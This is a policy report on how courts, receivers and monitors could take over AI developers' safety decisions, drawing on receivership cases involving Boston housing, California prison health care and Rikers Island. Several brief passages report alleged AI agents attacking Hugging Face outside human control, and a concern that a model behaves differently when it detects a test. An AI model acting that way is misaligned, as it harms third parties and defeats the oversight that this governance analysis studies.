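# Outside Control of AI Developers' Safety Decisions: Courts, Receivers and Monitors

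## What it means to give an outsider control of a company's decisions

Companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to use or sell. Under outside control, someone other than the company's managers has binding authority to make or block that decision, and the company faces a legal penalty if it disobeys. Courts in the United States have given outsiders this kind of authority over railroads, schools, public housing and prisons. In 2025 and 2026, state officials, nonprofits and a business rival sought various kinds of leverage over AI developers. The law involved is mostly American because most of the large developers and nearly all of the precedents are American.

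### The decisions at stake

A developer decides whether to start a training run, the long computation in which a model learns, and must then decide more than once whether to continue it. Its deployment decisions are whether to use the model inside the company (sometimes before training has finished), whether to release it, who gets access, which safeguards stay on, and whether to withdraw it later.

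An outsider who controlled only the release of models would have no power over how a company trains them or uses them internally. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over roughly two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models that should have stayed inside a research environment, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a suit against OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off while it trains and experiments. If that account is right, the harm resulted from decisions about training and internal use, and occurred without any release.

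It can also be hard to find where in a company a decision gets made. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If directors can learn of a release so late, an outsider who gets information only through the board may learn of it even later.

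### Where the power comes from and how far it goes

An outsider's power can come from a court order, a statute or an agreement. A court order requires a lawsuit and, for anything permanent, proof that the company broke the law. A statute can bind a whole class of developers before any of them has done wrong. An agreement binds only the parties that sign it, on terms they are willing to accept. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general is an agreement of this kind. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, the memorandum required the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, to add a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. Adding a director changes who takes part in decisions but does not let the state rule on a particular model.

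An outsider can be given different degrees of power. The weakest is the right to inspect, which lets the outsider read test results, query the model and talk to staff. An adviser gives an opinion that managers must hear but may ignore. A verifier checks whether a claim is true, such as a claim that a filter stops the requests it was built to stop. An outsider with a veto can block a decision but cannot choose what happens instead, and one with full control makes the decisions.

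These steps overlap. Verification becomes a veto as soon as a law or contract makes release depend on it. A veto applies only to actions the company proposes, so an outsider who can veto releases would also need a power to command to make the company withdraw a model it has already released, repair its safeguards or hire more security staff.

A veto's strength depends on the penalty for ignoring it. A company that ignores an adviser risks embarrassment. If it breaks an agreement, it risks a lawsuit, but the parties may argue for months over what the agreement meant while the model stays on sale. If it violates a statute, it faces whatever penalty the legislature chose. If it disobeys a court order, the court can hold it in contempt and impose fines or stronger remedies.

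### The instruments of a court

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and anyone bound by it who disobeys can be held in contempt. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Provisional and Final Remedies*, 2010) requires a federal judge to give reasons, state the terms specifically and describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail. The order binds the company, its officers, employees and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, once they have actual notice of it. An engineer who knew of an order against a release and went ahead could therefore be held in contempt, even if the board didn't know about the order.

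An injunction must be detailed, which limits what it can do about AI. An order to "release nothing dangerous" would not tell the company which releases were forbidden, so a judge would probably have to name a model, a test or a threshold. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing from the company if sworn facts show immediate and irreparable injury, but the order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the company consents to an extension. To get that order, or a preliminary injunction while the case is pending, any plaintiff other than the federal government must put up security against the costs and damages the order would cause if it turned out to be wrongful. A nonprofit that wanted to hold back a major commercial model might find the sum hard to raise.

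A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order and can enforce. The company negotiates the terms, but breaking them is contempt of court.

Judges can also appoint a special master, who finds facts or supervises part of a case and reports back. *Rule 53* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this with the parties' consent, or for work before or after trial that no available judge could do effectively and in time. The committee that drafted the current version noted that masters suit complex decrees, particularly where a party has been "resistant or intransigent". The master remains subordinate to the judge. If a party objects to a master's findings, the judge decides the point anew unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and a master can recommend holding someone in contempt but cannot order it. The parties normally pay the fees, and the judge can charge more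 to the side whose conduct made the appointment necessary.

A monitor is an outsider who checks and reports on an organisation's compliance without running it, while a receiver runs all or part of it. *Receiverships* (Hogan and Pezold, 2021) describes a receiver as a neutral person who takes control of property under litigation, typically a business, and has a duty to preserve it until the court decides what to do with it. An institutional receivership is instead meant to make a working institution obey the law. In Delaware company law, a custodian acts for a solvent company whose owners or directors are deadlocked. A court can appoint a custodian even if nobody has broken the law, and the custodian's job is to get a decision made, whether or not that decision is safe. An assessor, a common role in AI, is an outside evaluator who has access to a developer's models, records or staff and may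 or may not have the power to block anything.

An outsider's title is a poor guide to their powers, which are set out in the order appointing them. In *Perez v. Boston Housing Authority* (1980), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court listed more than a dozen names that courts had used for such appointees, including examiner, observer, visitor and ombudsman. The master in that case could for a time veto the housing authority's contracts worth $250,000 or more, subject to review by the judge. Receivers' powers vary just as much. The United States has no comprehensive federal receivership code, so the order of appointment serves as the receiver's operating manual, as National Law Review puts it.

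### Who decides in a disputed release

Suppose a developer has finished a model and its managers want to release it next week. The safety team objects because the model was too good at breaking into computer networks in its tests. With no outsider involved, the managers decide whether to release the model, or the board does if someone brings the dispute to it. The table shows how this changes when an outsider is involved.

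| Arrangement | Who decides whether the model goes out | If the company disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor with access only | Managers, who may hear the assessor's objection | No penalty for releasing anyway |
| Assessor with a veto by contract | Managers propose, the assessor can refuse | Lawsuit for breach of contract |
| Injunction | The judge, in advance, for the cases the order describes | Contempt |
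| Consent decree | The company and the plaintiff, in advance, through the terms they negotiated | Contempt |
| Special master | The judge, after reading the master's findings | Contempt, which the master may recommend |
| Monitor | Managers, within the existing rules; the monitor reports a breach | Depends on the order or agreement behind the monitor |
| Receiver with power over deployment | The receiver, under the judge's supervision | Contempt |
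| Custodian | The custodian, if the directors are deadlocked and the order covers the question | Contempt |

None of these arrangements guarantees that the safety team will get its way. A receiver could hear both sides and still release the model. Outside control moves the decision to someone else, and whether that person will be more careful than the managers depends on the incentives of the job.

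Injunctions and decrees also have gaps, because their drafters cannot foresee every dispute. If a decree requires an outside test of hacking ability, it covers the objection above. But if the safety team is worried that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and the decree does not address this, the managers can go ahead until someone obtains a new court order. Appointing a receiver leaves a much smaller gap, if any, because the receiver can respond to problems nobody foresaw. This is the main practical advantage of a receiver, and also the reason courts are so reluctant to appoint one.

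### From railroads to Boston

Courts first used receivers to manage property. In the nineteenth century, American judges appointed them to keep insolvent railroads running while creditors' claims waited. On 28 May 1884, agents of the financier Jay Gould obtained receivers from a federal court in St. Louis for Gould's own railway system, the Wabash. Some historians regard this as a break with the old law of receivership. Others find a precedent for every important feature of it and point out that judges had long refused to protect private contracts at the public's expense. A 1911 antitrust suit against the American Tobacco Company is more relevant to AI developers, because the Supreme Court indicated that a receiver might take charge of a company to make it comply with the law. In *Morgan v. McDonough* (1976), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, relied on that passage when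 it approved a receiver for a high school.

A federal court ordered South Boston High to integrate in 1974. Judge Garrity placed the school in temporary receivership on 9 December 1975, after a week of hearings, according to the District of Massachusetts' *Morgan v. Kerrigan* (1975). He had found that black students faced abuse and attacks, and that the faculty had voted not to cooperate with teams sent to help. The receiver had to transfer the headmaster and the football coach without loss of pay, review the staff and plan repairs. The court chose insiders as receivers, first an assistant superintendent and then Marion Fahey, the superintendent of Boston's schools. Garrity's 1978 order in *Morgan v. McDonough* ended the receivership. By then a second Boston case was well under way before a different judge, Paul Garrity. On 25 July 1979 he ordered the Boston Housing Authority, landlord to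 almost 50,000 people, into receivership, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Boston Housing Authority (B)* (1983). Harvard Kennedy School's *Managing the Boston Housing Authority* (1985) reports that Lewis Spence became its receiver the following year.

### How a court arrives at a receiver

The housing case followed the usual route and shows how long it can take. Nine tenants sued in February 1975. By the end of March the judge had found that probably the great majority of the authority's apartments violated the state sanitary code. With the violation settled, the parties fought over the remedy for nearly five years.

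In May 1975 the tenants asked for a receiver. The judge refused and appointed a master, Robert Whittlesey, to investigate and draw up plans. The court issued orders on leaking roofs, vacant apartments and dismissals of maintenance workers, but the authority often missed the deadlines, and the court held it in contempt for failing to supply a list of inadequate apartments. In his five-volume draft report of July 1976, Whittlesey described the maintenance programme as "an impenetrable morass" and found little sign that the authority's board grasped the problem. The tenants again asked for a receiver. This time the judge spent hundreds of hours helping the parties negotiate a 291-page consent decree, which took effect in June 1977. He turned to a receiver only after the decree had also failed.

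This sequence follows the rule that a court's order should intrude no more than is reasonably necessary to secure the legal right at issue. If a party ignores the order, the judge may make the next one more restrictive. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reasoned that after enough of these orders, the officials have already lost most of their discretion. The housing authority argued that appointing a receiver was different in kind and beyond a court's powers. The court thought that distinction artificial and saw the appointment as the last step in a process that began with the first injunction.

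Short of appointing a receiver, a federal judge can also have someone else perform a specific act that a judgment requires if the party fails to do it in time. Under Rule 70 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the disobedient party pays for this, and the act has the same legal effect as if that party had done it. A judge who had ordered a company to withdraw a model might use this rule, but the substitute would need access to the company's servers and would have to know how to use them.

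Rule 66, on receivers, contains no test for appointing one. It refers judges to the historical practice of the federal courts, which means the test comes from cases. For the First Circuit the question was whether the step was reasonable under the circumstances, and the Massachusetts judges later drew out what had counted in the South Boston case:

- The officials had repeatedly or continuously failed to obey an earlier decree.
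- Insisting further would foreseeably bring only confrontation and delay. (Leaders of the Boston School Committee had told the judge more than once that they would obey nothing but direct orders.)
- Nobody in charge looked able to turn the situation around within a reasonable time.
- Milder measures had run out, and the remaining alternative was to close the school.

The appeals court added that even then, only "the most compelling circumstances" justify a receivership. A receivership must end as soon as conditions allow and stay within its legal purpose. In the housing case, the Massachusetts court required a yearly hearing on whether to end it and allowed the judge to hand back separable functions earlier.

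The Massachusetts judges said that how hard board members were trying was not the question, because tenants were entitled to lawful housing and not merely to the board's best efforts. By the same reasoning, a private AI developer with a sincere and well-staffed safety team could lose control if it kept breaking a court order. A receiver's control can also be limited to part of an organisation, as in South Boston, where the receiver had one school and a list of tasks. The provision for returning separable functions suggests that a court could put a receiver in charge of a developer's deployment decisions and leave payroll and sales to its managers. That is an inference, and separating deployment from the rest of an AI business may be harder than separating one school from a school system.

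Receivership is in some ways easier to justify for a private company than for a public body. The federal judges in the school case worried most about displacing elected and appointed officials, a concern that largely disappears with a private firm. The Massachusetts court thought receivership less drastic for the housing authority partly because the authority resembled a business corporation. But both Boston judges had an established standard to enforce. One had a desegregation plan that had survived appeal, and the other had a sanitary code with minimum standards for an apartment. Without a comparable standard for AI models, a judge would have to supply one, and there are serious doubts about how well judges could do that.

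### Whether any AI developer has had a receiver

As of mid-November 2026, no court is known to have put an AI developer under a receiver for safety reasons. News outlets have reported requests to courts for other kinds of control.

The request that came closest to replacing a developer's leadership had little to do with safety. In April 2026 Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, asked that, if he won his suit, the court remove Sam Altman from the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and remove both Altman and Greg Brockman as officers of its business. Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk seeks removal of OpenAI's Altman, Brockman in lawsuit* (2026) reports his lawyers' argument that courts commonly remove a charity's leaders when they fail its public mission. If he had succeeded, the company would have chosen new leaders with the same powers as the old ones. Florida has asked for something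 closer to a veto, which would require OpenAI to get outside approval for new models.

The broadest request came on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in a California state court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which, the plaintiffs allege, AI agents acted without human control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an account on a small website, reports that the plaintiffs want the judge to freeze development of the most advanced models and that no court had ruled on the claims by the next day. A freeze would in one respect go further than a receiver, much as closing South Boston High would have gone further than putting Fahey in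 charge of it.

California's own suit against OpenAI seeks an injunction, civil penalties and other relief. Both California cases rely on the state's unfair competition law, and the plaintiffs in both must first persuade a court that the companies broke it. The Boston tenants had proved a violation within two months of filing, but a judge didn't order a receiver until four years after that.

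## California's prison medical receivership

In 2006 a federal judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons, and the receivership was still running twenty years later. It covered about 166,000 prisoners at the start. The receiver controlled only medical care, while the state continued to guard, house and feed the prisoners. The case is therefore a test of whether a court can control one part of a large organisation without running the rest.

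### A settlement that no prison carried out

The case, long known as *Plata v. Schwarzenegger* and now as *Plata v. Newsom*, began on 5 April 2001. Prisoners alleged that the state's medical care was so poor that it violated the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The state settled in June 2002. It promised to introduce new medical policies at seven prisons in 2003 and at five more each year after, and it agreed that the judge, Thelton Henderson, could appoint medical experts.

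In July 2004 those experts reported that many prison doctors were seriously deficient. That September the state agreed to a second order requiring an independent body to test the doctors' competence. By mid-2005 no prison had put the 2002 policies into practice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Re Appointment of Receiver* (2005). Henderson held six days of hearings, announced on 30 June 2005 that he would appoint a receiver, and published these findings on 3 October.

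The most quoted finding is that on average one prisoner died needlessly every six to seven days, or 52 to 61 a year. This was an extrapolation from an estimate by Dr Puisis, one of the court's experts, of one or two preventable deaths per prison per year. For 33 prisons, that gives 33 to 66 deaths a year, so the quoted figure is towards the top of the range. The state did not contest the estimate.

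The case reviews behind it were more reliable. The court's experts and the state's own consultant, Dr Shansky, reviewed about 193 deaths, mostly from August 2003 to August 2004, and judged 34 of them serious and probably preventable. The prison department sent those 34 files to doctors at the University of California at San Diego. By the time of the hearings, the doctors had finished 23 and found that serious errors had contributed to the death in 20 of them. In one case, a prisoner with a treatable heart infection repeatedly went to the medical staff, who kept sending him back to his housing unit. When he finally arrived with blue fingertips and very low blood pressure, a doctor tried to send him back again over a nurse's objections, then put him under observation in the prison instead of sending him to a hospital, and he died.

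Henderson also heard how the system had reached this point. About 80 percent of senior management posts in the health division were vacant. Roughly one prison doctor in five had a malpractice settlement, a restricted licence or another problem on their record. A pay study commissioned by the department found that its nurses earned 20 to 40 percent less than nurses in private jobs, but the state had done nothing about it.

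### Why the judge gave up on further orders

California's officials mostly admitted that they had failed and said they could not do better, whereas the officials in South Boston had been defiant. An undersecretary testified that medical care was not the prison department's business and never would be. Other officials said that contracting for information technology could take two years, and that getting an idea funded through the budget process took at least fourteen months.

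An exchange with a personnel official seems to have strongly influenced Henderson. The official testified that the state could not hire outside medical staff for work its own employees could do, except in an emergency. Asked for an example, the official described an agency that had needed to hire at once to receive federal funds. Henderson replied that prisoners would die while the state waited and that he could not think of a bigger emergency, but the official still would not agree.

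By 2005 the courts had added to the test for a receivership used in Boston. A judge now also considers whether there is grave and immediate harm, whether officials have acted in bad faith, whether they are wasting resources, and whether a receiver would be reasonably quick and efficient. The harm and the failure of milder measures count most. Henderson declined to find bad faith and said he did not need to.

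A prison case must also satisfy the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to restrain judges in such cases. The act requires an order about prison conditions to be narrowly drawn, go no further than necessary to correct the violation of a federal right, and use the least intrusive means of doing so. The judge must also give substantial weight to any harm the order would cause to public safety. The act does not apply to AI companies, but it makes *Plata* a fairly demanding precedent because the receivership had to pass a stricter test than most court orders.

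Henderson considered the alternatives to a receivership. He thought contempt penalties would only prolong a broken system, since the state said it was unable to comply. A special master would add little to the existing court experts, and cutting off the department's funds would take money from the patients. Closing prisons or releasing prisoners would intrude further on the state than a receiver would. He had invited the state to propose orders that would help it bypass its own bureaucracy, but it submitted none. The state did not oppose the receivership, and the unions representing the medical staff supported it.

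The prisoners' lawyers had asked for a temporary receiver with the limited job of improving the supply of doctors. Henderson was at first inclined to appoint one, then decided that the problems were too interconnected to fix separately. For example, good doctors would not come to work without usable medical records, and building a records system required good doctors and administrators. That reasoning counts against giving an outsider only one narrow power over an AI developer, such as power over releases.

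### What the appointment order transferred

The court's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006), dated 14 February, named Robert Sillen as receiver from 17 April. Most of the clauses in the nine-page order deal with a problem that the earlier orders had failed to solve.

The central clause transferred to the receiver all the legal powers that the Secretary of Corrections, the state's prison chief, held over the running and financing of prison medical care. The Secretary could not use those powers while the receivership lasted, but kept the job and every other power. Courts had often removed the responsible officials when they appointed a receiver. Henderson left them in place as a sign of trust, but warned that they had to keep earning it.

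The receiver could hire, fire, promote, transfer and discipline anyone whose work related to medical care, and create or abolish posts. He could sign new contracts and renegotiate old ones, including those with unions. He could buy, lease, repair and sell property and equipment. He also set the annual medical budget.

The receiver had to make all reasonable efforts to work within California's laws, regulations and contracts. If one of them clearly prevented him from doing his job, and no alternative was adequate, he had to ask the judge to waive it, and the judge would decide each request separately. With a waiver, he could bypass the hiring and pay rules that had blocked the state's officials.

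The order gave the receiver unlimited access to records, buildings, staff and prisoners, and let him arrive unannounced and interview people in confidence. Anyone who obstructed him risked contempt. This applied to employees and contractors as well as the officials named in the suit, and the state had to notify them of it. The receiver and his staff had the same legal immunity as the court, and the state had to indemnify them as it would the Secretary.

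The state paid all the costs of the receivership. It had to deposit $750,000 within 30 days to set up the receiver's office, and it paid for his staff and any policies he adopted. The judge approved the receiver's pay, received monthly accounts and required an independent audit of the office each year.

The receiver reported to Henderson, who could dismiss him at any time. Within about seven months he had to produce a plan with a timetable and measures of his own progress. The plan also had to recommend which parts of the 2002 and 2004 orders to keep. He had to report every two months and meet the judge after each report. An advisory board of up to five people could assist them both. The receivership had no deadline. It was to end once the judge found that the state had the "will, capacity, and leadership" to provide adequate care, and the receiver was expected to hand back parts of the system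 before then.

Much of this could be rewritten for an AI developer by replacing the Secretary with the chief executive and medical care with deployment. The test for ending the receivership would be harder to adapt, because Henderson could measure the prisons against an accepted standard of medical care and had outside doctors to apply it.

### Sillen and Kelso

Sillen was an experienced health administrator paid $650,000 a year, according to Prison Legal News' *Federal Court Seizes California Prisons Medical Care*. He treated the job as an emergency and the rest of the state government as part of the problem. His first public report, in June 2006, came with a press release headed *Problems Reach Deep Into State Government* (2006). By September he was planning 5,000 medical beds and a cap on patient intake at San Quentin, according to his office's *Receiver Announces Next Steps to Improve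 Prison Medical Care* (2006). In October Henderson waived state law so that Sillen could raise medical salaries, and no party objected to the *Order Granting Waiver of Law Re Employee Salaries* (2006). In May 2007 Sillen asked the judge, in his *Receiver's Motion to Modify Prior Orders*, to change the 2002 and 2004 orders.

On 23 January 2008 Henderson replaced him with Clark Kelso, a law professor who had been the state's chief information officer. Henderson wanted a more collaborative leader for the next stage. Kelso was still in office in 2026 and had by then filed 56 of the receivership's 62 regular reports.

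Confrontation and collaboration both had mixed results. Sillen, the confrontational receiver, obtained the pay waiver, probably the clearest single use of a power the state's own managers lacked. Kelso was more collaborative, but despite his ties to the state government, he soon asked Henderson to hold its leaders in contempt over money. His long tenure helped in other ways. Returning prisons to the state took years of cooperation with the department that would have to run them, which would have been difficult for a receiver in open conflict with that department.

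### Results, and who deserves the credit

Preventable deaths did not fall at first. In *Brown v. Plata*, its 2011 decision on prison crowding, the Supreme Court cited reviews that counted 66 preventable or possibly preventable deaths in 2006, 68 in 2007 and 66 in 2008. The count fell to 46 in 2009. These figures include deaths that were only possibly preventable, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2005 estimate, but they show no sign that the receivership saved many lives in its first three years.

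The drop in 2009 came before any court-ordered cut in the number of prisoners, so the receivership is its most plausible cause. But this is only one year's figure, and the Supreme Court declined to assess its significance. Later improvements are harder to attribute to the receivership, because by then the state held far fewer prisoners and its doctors had fewer patients.

The record on staffing is also mixed. In 2005 more than 15 percent of doctors' posts were vacant, and Henderson found that the department needed about 150 competent doctors to fill the gaps and replace the bad ones. According to *Brown v. Plata*, physician vacancy rates were as high as 25 percent during the crowding trial in late 2008. That could reflect new posts or the removal of poor doctors as well as weak recruitment. The receivership can take credit for the higher salaries, since the state had ignored its own pay study.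 It deserves less credit for the tighter hiring standards, because the department had stopped hiring primary care doctors without suitable qualifications at the beginning of 2005, more than a year before Sillen arrived.

Spending rose a great deal. The medical system cost about $1.2 billion a year when Sillen took over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Names Receiver to Fix Prison Health System*. Twenty years later the department was putting $4.1 billion of a $14.2 billion budget into health care programmes, according to Davis Vanguard's *Advocates Say Newsom's Budget Fails to Address Costly Elderly Incarceration* (2026). The later figure covers health care more broadly and neither is adjusted for inflation, so comparing them overstates the growth in medical spending. Henderson had predicted that a receiver would substantially reduce waste, but any savings did not bring the total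 down.

The clearest measure of progress is the number of prisons the receiver has handed back. He returned the first, Folsom, in July 2015, more than nine years after Sillen took office. By 1 June 2026, medical care at 31 prisons had returned to the Secretary's authority, though three of those prisons had since closed. Three other prisons remained under the receiver's direct control. *Notice of Filing of Receiver's Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report* (Kelso, 2026) gives these totals and records the latest transfer, of the California Health Care Facility on 3 March 2026.

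That transfer suggests that a prison can be returned to the state without an adequate rating from the state's inspector general, who inspects prison medical care independently of the receiver. In the same four-month reporting period, the inspector general rated the California Health Care Facility inadequate both for compliance with policy and for the treatment of individual patients. The inspector general gave San Quentin the same two ratings and gave two other prisons adequate ratings.

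San Quentin is also discouraging, because an earlier federal lawsuit had improved its medical care in the 1980s, and Dr Shansky testified in 2005 that the state had let those improvements lapse. Henderson toured the prison and found no sink in the main examining room, where about a hundred men a day were screened. Two decades of receivership have surely improved conditions, but the inspector's ratings suggest that the prison still has serious problems.

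Kelso also reports that 19,665 prisoners were receiving medication for addiction by the end of April 2026, and that overdose deaths fell between 2023 and 2024. It is hard to imagine the prison system Henderson described running a treatment programme on that scale. But overdose deaths also fell across the United States in 2024, so some of the decline in prisons might have happened without the receivership.

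### What the receiver could not control

The order required the state to pay for the receiver's decisions, but it did not let him take money from the treasury himself. In 2008 Kelso sought about $8 billion for construction and asked Henderson to hold the state's leaders in contempt for not providing it. The state opposed the motion in the California Attorney General's *Redacted Opposition to Motion for Order Adjudging Defendants in Contempt* (2008). Henderson ordered the state to pay an initial $250 million, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold.

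The state then asked Henderson to end the receivership and its construction plan. He refused in a March 2009 order. The state had accepted in 2005 that he had the power to appoint a receiver, but it opposed the receivership once it was asked to pay. The Ninth Circuit's *Marciano Plata, et al v. Arnold Schwarzenegger, et al* (2010) left the receivership in place, but Kelso had to settle for a much smaller building programme. In June 2026 five parts of the programme were still unfinished, and he expected the last to be ready in early 2027.

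A receiver at an AI company could spend the company's own money without needing a legislature to approve the funds. That money might not last long if the receiver stopped the company from releasing the products that brought it in.

The receiver ran the clinics but could not decide how many patients the state sent to them. The prisons held nearly twice as many people as they were designed for. Henderson could not order the state to reduce the prison population himself, because the Prison Litigation Reform Act allows only a panel of three judges to do so. A court must first have tried a less intrusive order and given it reasonable time to work, and the panel must then find that crowding is the primary cause of the violation and that nothing else will cure it.

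The prisoners in *Plata* joined those in *Coleman*, a separate case about mental health care. On 4 August 2009, Reinhardt, Karlton and Henderson (2009) ruled for them in *Opinion and Order*, and the panel later ordered the state to reduce its prison population to 137.5 percent of design capacity within two years. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four in *Brown v. Plata*, over dissents that attacked the lower courts for taking on the management of prisons. The majority held that the 2002 settlement in *Plata* counted as the earlier, less intrusive order that was required, and that the judges did not have to wait to see whether later efforts, including the receiver's, would succeed. It also agreed that crowding, which the receiver could not control, was the primary cause of the bad care.

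In 2021 Kelso recommended requiring prison workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19, including guards, who could carry the virus to prisoners. Judge Jon Tigar, who had taken over the case from Henderson, ordered it that September. The state and the guards' union appealed, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Under the Eighth Amendment, the prisoners had to show that officials were deliberately indifferent to a serious risk. The state had offered vaccines and taken other precautions, and the appeals court held that refusing to make vaccination mandatory was not deliberate indifference.

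Kelso may well have been right about the medicine, but the ruling shows that a receiver's expert opinion does not become law just because a court appointed him. If the law required an AI developer to take reasonable precautions, a receiver who wanted the best available ones could lose in the same way, at least if he needed a new court order to impose them.

### A second receiver, for mental health care

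Since 2025 California's prisons have had a separate receiver for mental health care. The mental health case, *Coleman*, is older than *Plata* and took the slower route that Henderson had rejected. A judge found the system unconstitutional in 1995 and appointed a special master. The special master's team grew to 32 people and received $14.1 million in 2024–25, according to the state prison department's *Class Action Budgetary Report* (2026).

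*Coleman* also tested fines, which Henderson had thought useless. In June 2024 Judge Kimberly Mueller held the state in contempt for leaving too many mental health posts empty and imposed fines of $112 million, according to Prison Legal News' *CDCR Held in Contempt, Fined $112 Million in Longstanding Litigation* (2025). San Quentin News' *Feds take over CDCR's mental health services* reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but struck out the part of the fines that exceeded the state's monthly savings on unpaid salaries. The two sides later agreed to spend the accumulated money mainly on bonuses for clinicians, according to the Prison Law Office's *Coleman v. Newsom*. The prospect of fines on this scale had not filled the posts, which supports Henderson's view, but the test was imperfect because the state spent much of the period appealing instead of paying.

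Mueller turned to a receiver in March 2025. Three candidates declined the job before she chose Colette Peters, a former director of the federal Bureau of Prisons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Colette Peters tapped to fix California prison mental health care* (2025). Peters spent four months drafting a plan as "receiver-nominee", which let the judge and both sides see what she intended before she had any power. Mueller ordered the receivership on 27 August 2025, according to Sharman's *Ousted BOP Director Appointed Receiver for CDCR Mental Health Care* (2025). Peters has the Secretary's powers over mental health care, including hiring and firing. Court documents described in Abridged's *A new Sacramento judge will oversee decades-old mental health case for prisons* (2025) estimate that the remaining work will take five to seven years and cost a quarter of a billion dollars. Mueller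 retired at the end of 2025 and left the case to another judge.

It is too early to say whether Peters will succeed. The Office of the Receiver's *Receiver's First Quarterly Report* (2026), which runs to January 2026, mostly covers hiring advisers, visiting prisons and preparing audits. The one change it reports in the prisons themselves concerns "triage plans", which prisons use when they are short of mental health staff. The number of prisons operating under these plans had fallen from seven in September 2025 to three, and no prison may now adopt a new one without Peters's approval. During 2026 her team was auditing about two dozen prisons to find out whether the department's own measures of care were reliable enough for it to monitor itself. The court will not end its oversight until the department can do so.

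## Rikers Island and Jackson's water system: a slow and a fast route to an outside manager

In October 2015 New York City settled a lawsuit by promising to curb violence by guards in its jails, chiefly those on Rikers Island, and accepting a court monitor. Ten years and three months later, a judge chose an outside manager to carry out those promises. In Jackson, Mississippi, a water treatment plant failed in August 2022, and an outside manager was running the water system by the end of November. Both managers answer to a federal judge and have powers that city officials used to hold. People were in danger in both cities, so the severity of the harm can't explain why one appointment took about forty times as long as the other.

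### Ten years of reports on Rikers

The New York case, *Nunez v. City of New York*, was the sixth class action over excessive force in the city's jails. The 2015 consent decree contained about 300 provisions, according to Vital City's *The State of New York City’s Jails, Mid-2024* (2024). Steve Martin, a corrections expert, became the monitor. He and his team could visit the jails, study records and videos, rate the city's compliance, give advice and report to the judge. In *Opinion and Order Regarding Appointment of a Nunez Remediation Manager*, Judge Laura Taylor Swain (2025) counted more than 50 public reports and over 700 recommendations from the monitoring team.

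In 2018 Martin warned that the pace of reform would become intolerable, and in 2019 he called it glacial. The city consented to a new order in August 2020, two more in the autumn of 2021 and an "action plan" in June 2022, but many of the promises in them repeated earlier ones.

By December 2021 Martin thought the decree's length had become an obstacle. He warned that if the department kept trying to carry out hundreds of provisions without setting priorities, it would come to a standstill. The action plan therefore focused on four basic matters, including how the department deployed its guards and whether it disciplined them promptly. The jails commissioner told Swain that he faced no legal obstacle. Thirteen months later, the monitor found no substantial progress.

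The monitor also depended on the department for information. In May 2023 he reported on five incidents from the previous month, involving deaths and serious injuries, and doubted that officials were giving him timely and accurate accounts. That November the department opened a special housing unit to reduce arson but did not give him the notice the decree required. He learned of the unit from an anonymous source the next day, and the department closed it less than 24 hours after it opened. An assessor at an AI company could be in the same position if managers began using a new model internally and told nobody outside the team.

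The prisoners' lawyers and the federal government asked for a contempt finding and a receiver on 17 November 2023. Three weeks later the mayor appointed a new commissioner, Lynelle Maginley-Liddie, and the city asked for a long extension so that she could shape its response. On 27 November 2024, Swain held the city in contempt of 18 provisions. The city had disputed few of the facts. The monitor's reports finally had some force, because they gave the judge a nine-year record that the city could hardly contest.

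### Violence under the monitor

In 2015 both sides accepted that guards were using force often enough to violate prisoners' constitutional rights. When Swain found the city in contempt nine years later, the rates of force, other violence, self-harm and deaths were higher than at the start. In the first half of 2025 the rates of force and of stabbings and slashings were still above their 2016 levels, according to the Queens Eagle's *Rikers Island still mired in violence as receivership looms*. Fifteen people died in custody during 2025, the most in three years, almost all from medical problems.

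In October 2023 Martin highlighted an especially violent week in which guards used force 145 times and there were 12 stabbings and 34 assaults on staff, according to News 12 New York. In October 2025, the New York City Department of Correction recorded 631 uses of force, or about nine for every 100 people in custody. That is roughly 142 a week, almost as many as in the week Martin had highlighted two years earlier. Stabbings and slashings were less frequent, at 20 for the month. The definitions behind the two counts may differ, but there is little sign that the use of force, which was the reason for the lawsuit, had fallen substantially.

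The jails might have deteriorated further without a monitor. But after nine years of detailed and mostly undisputed criticism from the monitor, the use of force was still no lower than the level that both sides had called unconstitutional.

### What the manager can do that the monitor could not

In 2025 Swain considered two proposals. The city wanted her to make Commissioner Maginley-Liddie a "compliance director" for up to five years, whom only the court could remove. The city's consultant endorsed this plan, though many of his ideas for improving the jails matched advice the monitor had given years before. Swain praised the commissioner but rejected the plan because Maginley-Liddie would still report to the mayor on ordinary business, and the mayor could influence her even without the power to fire her. The prisoners' lawyers and the federal government wanted a receiver with power over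 everything in the court's orders. Swain thought their proposal lacked a plan for returning the jails to the city.

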